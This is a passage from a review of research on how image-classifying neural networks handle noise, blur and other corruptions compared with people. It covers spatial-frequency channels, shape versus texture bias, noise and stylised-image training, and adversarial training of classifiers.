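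The correlated noise that Jang and colleagues used loses power with frequency just as photographs do, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same at every frequency. Relying on coarse structure therefore helps an observer under white noise, which masks fine detail more, but not under correlated noise. If the standard networks depend on fine detail more than people do, this would explain why white noise impaired them more than correlated noise did.

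Neural networks can classify images using high-frequency detail alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on pictures containing only high frequencies. The networks classified half of them correctly, even though the pictures look almost blank to people. This detail is useful for labelling clean photographs, and ordinary training doesn't discourage networks from relying on it.

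The signal-to-noise account explains why white noise would be especially harmful to networks, which the shape hypothesis did not. But this explanation does not depend on shape. Broad zebra stripes are a texture, and they would survive white noise better than the outline of a bicycle spoke. The account supports the shape hypothesis only to the extent that the textures networks use are fine and the shapes people use are coarse.

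### Is a wide channel a defect?

In 2023 Subramanian and colleagues suggested that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. But a network might also have a wide channel because it extracts useful information from more of the picture. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) compared 18 networks with ideal observers, mathematical procedures that make the best possible decision from the information available. The ideal observers relied most on the lowest frequencies and progressively less on higher ones, with no narrow channel. The networks' channels were about two octaves wide on average in this task, which used all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

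By that standard the networks use too few frequencies, and people presumably do too. A narrow channel discards information, and its benefit depends on the kind of noise. Peiris and colleagues also found that the networks' efficiency under white noise was about 0.00007 of the ideal. On the usual definition of efficiency, the networks needed about 14,000 times as much signal energy as the ideal, or 120 times the contrast. Letting in a few extra octaves can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must come from what the networks do with the frequencies they already use.

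Narrowband noise no longer reliably disrupts object recognition in neural networks. In *When Machines Outshine Humans in Object Recognition, Benchmarking Dilemma*, Darvishi Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) found that many recent models recognise objects in this noise better than people do. They attributed this to larger models and larger, more informative training sets.

### Channel width and shape bias

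Across the 76 networks, those with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variance in shape bias. Bandwidth, centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity together accounted for 51%, though none of the three describes shape. Humans fit the trend, with the narrowest channel and the highest shape bias.

It is still a correlation among networks that differ in many ways. Most networks had a shape bias of only 10% to 20%, and the higher scores came largely from vision transformers and big convolutional networks, many of them trained on much more than ImageNet. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, one of the 76, is more informative because its training targeted texture directly. Its shape bias is 81%, nearly four times that of the ordinary ResNet-50, but its channel is about as wide, with a fitted bandwidth of 3.7 octaves against 4.0. Two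 ordinary ResNet-50s in the collection differ by more than that (4.0 and 4.5).

Changing the spatial frequencies in test images changes a network's shape bias. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images for a large vision transformer trained on captioned web pictures, without retraining it. Its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the human level. The blur removes fine texture from the cue-conflict images, which leaves the network little except shape to go on. The same blur lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72% across 17 tests with distorted, stylised and otherwise altered pictures.

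In this case, shape bias rose while robustness fell. The result shows that a network can reach a human-level shape bias without any new ability to recognise shapes. It isn't a fair test of the strong form of the shape hypothesis, though, because blurring also removes information that the network had learned to use.

### Adversarial training widens the channel

In adversarial training, an algorithm searches at every step for the small change to each training picture that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered picture. Subramanian and colleagues had ten versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how large these changes were allowed to be, so here they could examine cause and effect, not just correlation. Stronger adversarial training made the networks more robust to attacks and widened their channels, unevenly, from about 4.5 octaves to about 6.

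Adversarial training helps networks resist attacks, as people do, but it makes their sensitivity to noise less like that of people. Filtered noise that would not bother a person disrupts these networks over an even wider range of frequencies than before the training.

Two details make the result less secure. Across the adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties accounted for 66% of the variance in accuracy under a strong attack. Under a weaker, more commonly used attack, bandwidth and accuracy were no longer significantly correlated, probably because even light adversarial training was enough to resist it. The low contrast of the pictures is a more serious problem. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on small photographs in which adversarial training cut accuracy from 86% to 55% under the most severe loss of contrast. If a network's accuracy on low-contrast pictures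 is already close to 50%, a little noise in any band will push it below the threshold, which alone would make its channel look wide. Subramanian and colleagues corrected for differences in noise-free accuracy in some of their networks and got very similar channels, so the distortion may be small.

### Gains at one end of the spectrum, losses at the other

Yin and colleagues had already found that robustness at high frequencies can cost robustness at low ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures with added white noise, and another on pictures from which a filter had removed the high frequencies. This is how accurate the networks were, averaged over the five severities of each corruption:

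| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Trained with white noise | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% |
| Lower contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% |

Because the noise-trained network was trained on Gaussian noise, its results on the other corruptions are more interesting. Like the filtered network, it improved on blur, which destroys fine detail, and got worse on fog and low contrast, which mainly alter coarse structure. Training with white noise apparently makes a network rely less on the high frequencies that blur removes and more on the low frequencies that fog disturbs.

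Yin and colleagues found more direct support for this reading by adding a single wave of fixed strength to each picture and varying its frequency. Ordinary networks failed at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made them much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the very lowest.

Adversarial training had similar effects on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. It raised accuracy from 57% to 80% on frosted-glass blur but lowered it from 90% to 73% on fog. The adversarially trained network was worse overall, with a mean corruption error of 108 when the ordinary network's error is set to 100. These results agree with the masking study about low frequencies but are harder to reconcile with it about high frequencies, where Yin and colleagues found a clear gain in robustness. However, they used full-contrast pictures only 32 pixels wide.

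Frequency alone doesn't predict whether training on one corruption will help with another. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy on the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry too much of a natural image. AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations that its developers had tuned for accuracy on clean photographs, did help with fog. Even without its brightness and contrast changes, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy on fog from 90% to 95% and on shot noise from 68% to 78%. Varied training can thus improve robustness to both low- and high-frequency corruptions, which matters for stylised training because that also adds variety.

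### Which information an observer uses, and why

Masking shows which frequencies an observer's answers depend on, but not why the observer depends on them or what it extracts from them. An object's contours and texture overlap in frequency, and a sharp edge has power across the whole spectrum. An observer's channel might also be narrow because of its optics, its training, or a later stage that discards other frequencies, and the masking curve could look the same in each case.

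Brain imaging gives some idea of the reason in people. Subramanian and colleagues (2026) showed noisy pictures to ten volunteers in a scanner and used a classifier to predict the object from the activity in each of several visual areas. Noise disrupted the classifier over a band about two octaves wide in every area, from the first stage of visual cortex to the late stages that respond to whole objects. But halving the classifier's accuracy took eight times as much noise power in the late stages as in the first. The early visual system seems to set the width of the channel, and later processing makes recognition more tolerant of noise without narrowing it. A network with the same channel width would therefore have only part of what makes people robust.

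Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether a shift in frequencies causes robustness to attacks by producing the shift and measuring its effect. They started from small networks that had learned to classify pictures into 50 classes while matching the brain activity that pictures evoke in people. Networks matched to later visual areas resisted attacks better.

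Shao and colleagues estimated which frequencies each network relied on from the attacks that fooled it, since an efficient attack puts its limited power where the network is most sensitive. The share of attack power between 28 and 56 cycles per image, the human channel according to the 2023 estimate, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness. The share below 3.5 cycles per image also correlated with robustness (0.87).

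They then trained new networks without any brain data and steered them towards these bands. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they left one band intact and scrambled the phases of all other frequencies, so that only the intact band was informative. The networks came to rely more on the chosen band. Steering towards the human channel made networks less robust than ordinary ones, and altering 50% of the pictures reduced robustness more than altering 30%. Steering towards low frequencies improved robustness only slightly at best, although it shifted the networks' reliance much further than training with brain data had. Steering towards both bands also made the networks less robust.

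Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations and contributes little to the robustness. The link between channel width and shape bias calls for the same caution, and it rests on weaker correlations. Their experiment does not settle the matter for noise, because resisting a tailored attack is a different task from recognising objects in random noise. They also assumed that the human channel spans 28 to 56 cycles per image. If the later analysis of the human data is right, people use a band about an octave lower, and the experiment steered the networks towards detail that is too fine.

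## Training networks on noisy images

The most direct way to make a network robust to noise is to add noise to its training images. This method doesn't depend on any theory of shape or spatial frequency, so it serves as a baseline for methods that do. If training on stylised images improves robustness no more than training on noisy images, the improvement is weak evidence for the importance of shape.

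### Better than people on one distortion

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on the distortions that standard networks had handled poorly. They gave ResNet-50 16 outputs instead of 1,000 and trained it from random weights on the ImageNet pictures in the 16 everyday categories, about a fifth of the full set. They trained each network on one kind of distortion, at strengths drawn at random from the levels used in the tests.

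These specialised networks consistently beat people by a large margin on the distortion they were trained on. Under uniform white noise of width 0.35, people were right 46% of the time and the specialised network more than 70%. Jang and colleagues point out that training and testing used the same photographs, which probably inflates the networks' scores.

The improvement rarely carried over to other distortions. Training on one helped slightly with a few others and reduced accuracy on some. Most surprisingly, a network trained on salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise scored close to the 6.25% expected from random guessing when tested on uniform noise, and a network trained on uniform noise did as badly on salt-and-pepper noise, though the two look much alike to people. Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out uniform noise for one network and salt-and-pepper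 noise for the other. Both networks did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise. The researchers concluded that training on distortions may not be enough, since nobody can train a network on every possible distortion.

### Milder noise and a better starting point

Rusak and colleagues got noise training to transfer further. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in small steps, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. Of the noise strengths they tried, about σ = 0.5 worked best, which is somewhat harsher than the harshest setting of ImageNet-C. Average accuracy rose from 27% to 58% on the three noise corruptions, and from 42.3% to 47.1% on the other twelve corruptions, which the network had not trained on. Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

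Robustness to one kind of noise can transfer to another. Because Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues trained another network on speckle noise, which is not one of the fifteen and is stronger in brighter areas. Accuracy rose from 29% to 55% on Gaussian noise and from 24% to 49% on impulse noise.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Rusak and colleagues emphasise the strength of the noise. The earlier study trained with noise as wide as w = 0.9 on pictures at 30% contrast. Relative to the picture, and ignoring clipping, that is about as strong as σ = 1.7 on a full-contrast photograph, more than four times the harshest setting of ImageNet-C. The earlier study also tested transfer at a harsher level, equivalent to about σ = 0.67. The initial weights matter too, because Rusak and colleagues got worse results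 when they trained from random weights. Finally, half of their training pictures were clean. No experiment has completely separated these differences, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Fewer noisy pictures may be enough if the test noise is of a kind the network saw in training. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) found that corrupting 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures sharply reduced a network's loss (the quantity that training minimises) on corrupted test pictures. Raising the share above 10% made little further difference.

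Very strong noise leaves a network with little to learn from. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, worked out what remains for a simple kind of network in which each number in a layer depends on every number in the layer before. They replaced a share p of the pixels in small pictures of digits, Japanese characters and clothes with random values. When p is close to 1, the score that a very wide network gives to a class is approximately:

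score = constant + random error + b · (1 − p) · n · m

Here n is the number of training pictures per class, and m measures how well the test picture matches the average clean picture of its class, relative to the average of all classes. The constant b depends on the network's design. The random error grows only with the square root of n, so the ratio of the useful part of the score to the error is proportional to (1 − p) · √n. If the share of intact pixels, 1 − p, halves, the network needs four times as many pictures per class to keep the same ratio.

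Such a network has in effect learned one average picture per class. This works quite well for centred digits, but the average of a thousand dog photographs is mostly a blur, so the same rule would probably fail on ImageNet. In experiments with digits, Tahmassebpur and colleagues also found that accuracy was highest when the training and test pictures had about the same level of corruption. Networks trained for a particular level therefore have an advantage even within one kind of noise.

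### Learning the worst noise

Rusak and colleagues also replaced Gaussian noise with noise that a second network, the generator, learned to produce. The generator turns random numbers into noise, treating each pixel separately so that the noise in neighbouring pixels stays independent. Training adjusts the generator to increase the classifier's errors and the classifier to reduce them, while the overall size of the noise stays fixed. Half of the classifier's training images are clean, 30% carry the generator's current noise, and 20% carry noise from its earlier stages so that the classifier stays robust to that noise too. A new generator starts from scratch three times in each pass through the training set.

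Rusak and colleagues measured how much Gaussian noise it takes to make each network misclassify the median image. Converted to σ, the amount was about 0.1 for the ordinary ResNet-50, 0.2 after training with Gaussian noise, and 0.5 after training with learned noise. Training with learned noise also transferred slightly better than Gaussian noise to the twelve corruptions other than noise, reaching 47.7% accuracy.

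Adversarial training differs from this method in tailoring the noise to each picture. The difference matters because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored only 29.1% on ImageNet-C overall, ten points below the ordinary network, and 5.8% on the fog images.

### A noise-trained network as a model of human vision

Jang and colleagues compared a noise-trained network with people's performance on individual pictures and with their brain activity, because matching human accuracy alone would not show that the network recognises noisy objects as people do.

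Training started from VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, and continued on 20,800 greyscale pictures from 16 categories. Training at a single noise level made the network more robust but less accurate on clean pictures. Mixing clean and noisy pictures solved this problem, and worked best when the noisy ones were hard, with an object weight of w = 0.2. At w = 0.1 the task became too difficult and the network learned less well. The final network was trained on clean pictures and on pictures with white or correlated noise, with w between 0.2 and 0.99.

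On new photographs, this network had lower thresholds than all 20 volunteers for both kinds of noise. A network can therefore be more accurate than people on a familiar kind of noise even when it has not seen the photographs before. This network also tolerated white noise better than correlated noise, as people do but most standard networks do not.

The noise-trained network also better predicted which objects people could recognise early as they emerged from white noise. Its thresholds for individual pictures correlated with human thresholds at 0.53, compared with 0.24 for the standard VGG-19, which had the same amount of extra training but on clean pictures. The noise-trained network therefore accounted for 28% of the variance in human thresholds between pictures, compared with 6% for the standard network. The correlation between two halves of the volunteers was 0.94.

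After naming each object, the volunteers painted over the parts of the picture they had relied on. Jang and colleagues compared these areas with the pixels that contributed most to each network's answer. On nearly clean pictures both networks matched people well, but in heavy noise only the noise-trained one did.

To compare the networks with the brain, the researchers scanned eight volunteers as they looked at 16 object pictures, each shown clean, in white noise and in correlated noise. For every pair of these 48 images, they calculated how similar the activity patterns were in each brain area and in each layer of both networks. A layer corresponds well to an area if the same pairs are similar in both. The first three layers of the two networks corresponded equally well to the brain. From the fourth layer up, the noise-trained network corresponded better, both to early visual areas and to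 later areas that respond to whole objects. Any network that can still tell objects apart in noise would probably show some of this improvement, whatever method it uses, because the human brain can also tell them apart.

To find out where in the network the robustness arises, Jang and colleagues measured how closely each layer's response to a noisy picture resembled its response to the clean version. In the standard network, this similarity fell in each successive part of the network. In the noise-trained network, it rose progressively in later layers for white noise and stayed nearly constant for correlated noise. The filters in the first layer hardly changed, so the network had not simply learned to remove white noise by blurring its input. Jang and colleagues think it learned to combine information over larger and larger regions, so that independent errors cancel out.

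### Training people as well

If human robustness also comes from learning, adults should be able to improve with practice. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) trained 20 people on 800 pictures over four sessions of about an hour each. As in the earlier experiment by Jang and colleagues, objects from the same 16 categories emerged from white noise, and volunteers earned a small bonus for fast, correct answers. Tests before and after training used new pictures, shown for 200 milliseconds, and adjusted the noise after each answer to find each volunteer's threshold.

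Volunteers became more robust to noise after training on 800 noisy pictures. Six standard networks trained on the same pictures started far behind the volunteers but ended with about the same thresholds. The networks needed far fewer noisy examples than the size of ImageNet might suggest, though they had already learned to recognise clean objects and went through the pictures 100 times.

A second experiment tested whether the improvement was specific to the objects in the training pictures. Sixteen people trained on 400 noisy pictures of animals and another sixteen on 400 noisy pictures of inanimate objects such as teapots and jeeps. Jang and Tong then tested everyone on both. They trained networks in the same way, but added clean pictures of the other group. Some of these networks had first trained on pictures from all 16 categories with moderate noise (w between 0.6 and 1), until they were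 about as robust as people were before training.

| Observer | Change on trained categories | Change on untrained categories |
|---|---|---|
| People | Improved | No significant change |
| Standard networks | Improved greatly | Improved moderately |
| Networks with earlier training on moderate noise | Improved | No general improvement |

People's gains were thus specific to the trained categories, while those of standard networks partly carried over to untrained ones. The human evidence is stronger for animals, where all 16 people in the group improved. In the other group, 13 of 16 improved on inanimate objects, but the group's gains on trained and untrained categories did not differ statistically significantly.

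Jang and Tong located the two kinds of learning in different parts of VGG-19. Training only the first four layers produced mostly general gains, while training only the last seven produced gains mostly limited to the trained categories. They infer that people's early visual processing is already well adapted to noise, and that the laboratory training refined later stages, which represent whole objects.

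They think people acquire the general part from everyday encounters with rain, snow and fog. Training the networks showed that learning could produce the human pattern, but the volunteers were robust from the start, so an inborn tolerance of noise would also produce it. Jang and Tong also did not train a group on clean pictures, so some of the improvement may come from practice at telling these categories apart rather than from practice with noise.

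For their conference poster *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on pictures with blur, Gaussian noise, uniform noise or simulated snow, fog and rain. They compared each network's thresholds with those of 20 people for blur and 20 for noise. Training on weather improved robustness noticeably less than training on noise did, and mild noise helped about as little as weather. All the altered pictures brought the networks' thresholds closer to people's, and strong noise brought them closest. Parde and colleagues attribute the difference to how severely the pictures were altered. If they are right, ordinary bad weather may not be enough to explain human robustness, unless people often see much worse conditions than the simulated ones.

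### How far the robustness carries

Jang and colleagues retested the salt-and-pepper result with images made using the Tübingen study's method. A VGG-19 trained on clean images and images with Gaussian noise handled salt-and-pepper noise well. Both types of noise have power at all spatial frequencies, so frequency does not easily explain the earlier failure. The differences in training are a more likely cause.

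Robustness transferred less well between noises with different frequency content. Training VGG-19 on white noise alone did not make it robust to correlated noise, and training it on correlated noise alone did not make it robust to white noise. Training on correlated noise improved accuracy on pictures with only fine detail but somewhat reduced it on blurred ones. Training on both noises kept the improvement without reducing accuracy on blurred pictures.

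Training on artificial noise helped with real bad weather. Jang and colleagues collected 102 photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog and 102 in clear conditions. The noise-trained network did better than the standard one on the bad-weather photographs and equally well on the clear ones. The test covered only eight kinds of vehicle, so it is weak evidence about other objects.

Jang and Tong tested a wider range of corruptions and found that training on Gaussian noise helped with pixelation, JPEG compression and other kinds of noise, but hardly with blur. Rusak and colleagues, who trained on all of ImageNet instead of a few hundred pictures, did find some improvement on blur, such as from 39% to 47% on defocus blur. Training on blur appears to transfer more widely. It gave the broadest gains in the comparison by Parde and colleagues, and the blur-trained networks in *Improved modeling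 of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024) also became more robust to several kinds of noise.

Noise can also go inside the network instead of into the picture. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tried this with a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing:

1. They trained the network normally, then ran clean and altered versions of the same pictures through it.
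2. At the second layer, they measured how much the alteration changed each activation (the numbers a layer passes on) and which activations changed together.
3. They froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest on clean pictures, adding random noise to the activations with the same pattern of joint changes.

The retrained layers process no altered pictures during retraining, but they learn to ignore the directions in which the alteration shifts the activations. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with this structured noise, 29% with unstructured noise of the same overall strength, and 30% with none. For pictures with Gaussian noise, accuracy was 82%, 62% and 59%, respectively.

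These results come from networks whose internal noise matched the alteration in the test. When the noise was derived from a different alteration, Preble and colleagues found little or no benefit in most cases. The main exceptions were Gaussian and impulse noise, which transferred well to each other, and brightness and snow, which did so to a lesser degree. This is probably because each kind of alteration shifts the activations in its own directions, so learning to ignore one set doesn't help with another. Preble and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. They tested transfer between these alterations only in this small network, so the pattern may be weaker in networks trained on ImageNet.

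### Noise training compared with stylised training

Rusak and colleagues compared their networks with a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures, the standard method for raising shape bias. They also included AugMix, which blends differently edited copies of the same picture. The table gives accuracy for each:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean pictures | All of ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
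|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Learned noise, slightly correlated | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| Learned noise, slightly correlated, plus stylised pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

The last column is the fairest comparison because it leaves out the corruptions that resemble the training noise. In that column, training on plain Gaussian noise did as well as training on stylised pictures, so a network can gain this much robustness without being deliberately trained to rely on shape. Noise training might still increase reliance on shape as a side effect, since white noise hides fine texture before it hides large outlines, but accuracy alone can't show whether it does.

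Adding stylised images to training with learned noise raised accuracy from 44% to 55% on fog, from 39% to 48% on snow and from 41% to 49% on low contrast, but slightly reduced it on defocus and zoom blur. Noise training alone helps little with fog and low contrast. Plain Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 31 points on the noise corruptions but by only 5 on the rest. The harder test for a shape-based method is therefore whether it helps with corruptions unlike any in training, and whether any gain comes from shape or just from more varied training images.

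## Training on stylised images

Stylised images contain no added noise, blur or fog, so if training on them helps a network handle those corruptions better, the network has become robust in the strict sense. Geirhos and colleagues introduced this training in the same 2018 paper as the cue-conflict images. They concluded in the subtitle that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness".

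### People and networks on conflicting cues

Ninety-seven volunteers took part in nine experiments for that paper, which used the Tübingen procedure of briefly shown pictures and sixteen icons. People and networks differed most clearly on cue-conflict images. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while VGG-16 (17.2%) and GoogLeNet (31.2%) preferred texture, as did ResNet-50, AlexNet, much deeper networks, and a network trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

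Geirhos and colleagues also told a second group of volunteers to ignore the textures, and its answers were almost the same as those of the first group, which had neutral instructions. A third group, told to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, still showed a substantial shape bias. People therefore seem to use shape by default and find it hard to stop.

### Replacing texture with paint

Networks may rely on texture because texture is enough to classify ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested this idea with Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture is useless for classification. They repainted every photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. They used each painting for about 16 photographs of unrelated things, so its style gave no clue to the class.

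The repainting used AdaIN, a fast style-transfer method by Huang and Belongie. A trained network turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps, each of which records how strongly one visual feature is present at every position. AdaIN then changes every value in the photograph's maps:

new value = painting's mean + painting's spread · (old value − photograph's mean) ÷ photograph's spread

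The means and spreads (standard deviations) are those of the same feature in each picture. Suppose a feature has a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 in the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a spread of 3 in the painting. A position with the value 4 is two spreads above the photograph's mean, so it becomes 5 + 3 · 2 = 11, two spreads above the painting's mean. The feature is still unusually strong in the same places, which preserves the layout, but its mean and spread now match the painting's. A second network turns the altered maps back into a picture. A different, slower method produced the cue-conflict images, so the networks' training and test images came from different algorithms.

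To test whether stylising removes texture as a clue, Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of a picture and cannot relate one patch to another. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised images. The full ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. This suggests that stylising removes most of the useful information in small patches.

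A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on stylised images, whereas one trained on stylised images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape-based features transfer well. The comparison slightly favours the model trained on stylised images, because it started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet.

After training on stylised images alone, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture can learn either preference, which suggests that the texture bias comes from the training images. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that convolutional networks trained on images with conflicting shape and texture cues learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape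 or Texture*, estimated that stylised training also raises the share of numbers inside the network that encode shape, mainly in its last two stages.

### Four training mixtures

Geirhos and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50. One had trained only on ordinary images, one on stylised images, and one on both together. The last started from the network trained on both and then had further training (fine-tuning) on ordinary images alone. They called it Shape-ResNet, but the paper gives a shape bias only for the first two. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, later measured it for all four:

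| Training images | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error, all 15 | Mean corruption error, three noises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.1% | 76.7 | 81.3 |
| Stylised | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 | 72.2 |
| Both | about 33% | 74.6% | 69.3 | 67.0 |
| Both, then ordinary | about 20% | 76.7% | 73.8 | 76.8 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias has the worst overall corruption error. It does better than the ordinary network on ten of the fifteen corruptions, including all three kinds of noise, but much worse on brightness changes, JPEG compression, and defocus and zoom blur. The network trained on both stylised and ordinary images has the lowest error and does better than the ordinary network on thirteen corruptions, with a shape bias of only a third. Shape-ResNet is as biased towards texture as the ordinary network, but somewhat more robust.

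Part of the stylised network's poor score comes from its low accuracy on clean pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper also measured average accuracy on ImageNet-C, including four extra corruptions. Dividing that by clean accuracy shows how much each network keeps:

- ordinary: 54%
- stylised: 66%
- both: 63%
- both, then ordinary: 57%

By this measure the stylised network is the most robust of the four, which is much more favourable to the shape hypothesis. But the gains in robustness still don't closely match the gains in shape bias. Adding stylised images to ordinary ones raises shape bias by about 12 points and the share kept by 9. Then removing the ordinary images raises shape bias by another 48 points but the share kept by only 3.

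Shape-ResNet's slightly higher clean accuracy is weak evidence that shape helps with ordinary photographs. Its shape bias is no higher than the ordinary network's, and it had far more training, since Geirhos and colleagues used published weights for the ordinary network and didn't train it further. Their results on object detection, where a network must draw a box around each object, have a similar problem. They expected shape to help because a box follows an object's outline. The detection score rose from 70.7 with the ordinary network to 74.0 with the network trained on both ordinary and stylised images and 75.1 with Shape-ResNet. But it was 70.6 with the stylised network, the only one of the four that mostly relies on shape.

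### Against people

Geirhos and colleagues compared the stylised network with people on eight distortions from the 2018 Tübingen experiments, reusing the human answers. The distortions were uniform white noise, phase noise, lower contrast, high-pass filtering, blur and three kinds of eidolon. The network hadn't trained on any of them, but it did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on all except blur. It came close to people overall, and matched or beat them on some distortions. Geirhos and colleagues published these results as curves, without thresholds, so a ratio like the one for white noise in the study by Jang and colleagues can't be calculated.

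Stylised training increased humans' advantage over the network on blurred images. This does not fit the shape hypothesis well, because blur preserves large outlines and should therefore favour a network that relies on shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges. Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements are consistent with this explanation. On images that kept only low spatial frequencies, the stylised network retained 56% of its clean accuracy, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. A network can therefore have a high shape bias and still depend more than usual on fine detail.

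The stylised network rivalled people in this comparison but scored worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The number of classes probably explains much of this difference. The human comparison used sixteen everyday categories, so confusing two breeds of dog did not count as an error. On undistorted pictures, the stylised network was only a few points less accurate than the ordinary one with these sixteen categories, but 16 points less accurate with all 1,000 classes. Fur and feathers matter more for telling breeds apart than for telling a dog from a bird. The network also had an advantage over people because it was trained on both clean and stylised versions of the test photographs.

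### From shape bias to robustness

The reasoning behind the paper's conclusion can be set out in four steps:

1. Stylising removes texture as a clue to the class.
2. A network trained on stylised images therefore relies more on shape.
3. Such a network is also more robust to distortions it has not trained on.
4. Reliance on shape therefore makes networks robust, and it explains why people are robust too.

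The BagNet results support the claim that texture stops being useful, and the cue-conflict results support the claim that reliance on shape rises, though the cue-conflict test may favour networks trained on stylised images. Robustness also rises, with the exceptions above, but the experiments don't test whether reliance on shape causes this.

Stylising also exposes the network to the colours, contrasts and brushwork of tens of thousands of paintings, which makes it hard to attribute gains in robustness to shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper describe stylising as "an extreme form of augmentation". A network that has to recognise objects in many painting styles may learn to ignore changes in colour, contrast and grain in general, and many ImageNet-C corruptions are changes of this sort. Shape bias and robustness would then rise together without one causing the other. *Clarifying Myths About the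 Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) makes the same objection to shape-promoting augmentations in general. Edge maps lack the variety of paintings, and Mummadi and colleagues found that training with them could give a higher shape bias than stylised training but lower accuracy on corrupted pictures.

Other augmentations can make networks more robust without giving them a strong preference for shape. PRIME, a mixture of random image transformations, gives ResNet-50 a shape bias of 32%, about the same as training on stylised and ordinary images together. But in Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 55.3%, compared with 46.9% for the stylised mixture and 41.1% for ordinary training. Another network in their collection, trained on noisy images, has a shape bias of 51%. Noise training can evidently raise shape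 bias as a side effect, so a robust network's high shape bias may result from the training that made it robust.

Adversarial training raises shape bias without any stylised images. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three networks. To remove the effect of clean accuracy, they used only corrupted pictures whose originals both versions classified correctly:

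| Network | Shape bias, ordinary → adversarial | Accuracy on ImageNet-C, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26% → 65% | 35% → 45% |
| GoogLeNet | 25% → 66% | 58% → 39% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% → 70% | 57% → 49% |

Shape bias rose by about the same amount in all three, but robustness rose in one and fell in the other two. These results show that raising shape bias is not enough by itself to improve robustness. They don't refute the strong form of the hypothesis, because adversarial training has other effects that could hide a benefit from shape bias.

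The best evidence on the other side comes from a method that varies only the labels. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) gave ImageNet pictures the texture of other ImageNet pictures. They trained one network to classify each picture by the source of its shape, another by the source of its texture, and a third by both. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 47.6% with shape labels, 41.8% with texture labels and 48.3% with both. The network trained on texture labels was hardly more robust than an ordinary network, although it saw the same kind of varied pictures as the other two.

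Exposure to stylised images is therefore not enough to make a network robust, but this doesn't show that shape bias improves robustness. A network that learns to name the texture gets no practice at recognising the same object under different surfaces, which ordinary augmentation provides. The network trained with both labels was also slightly more robust than the one trained with only shape labels, despite a slightly lower shape bias (26% against 28%).

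### Other ways to promote shape

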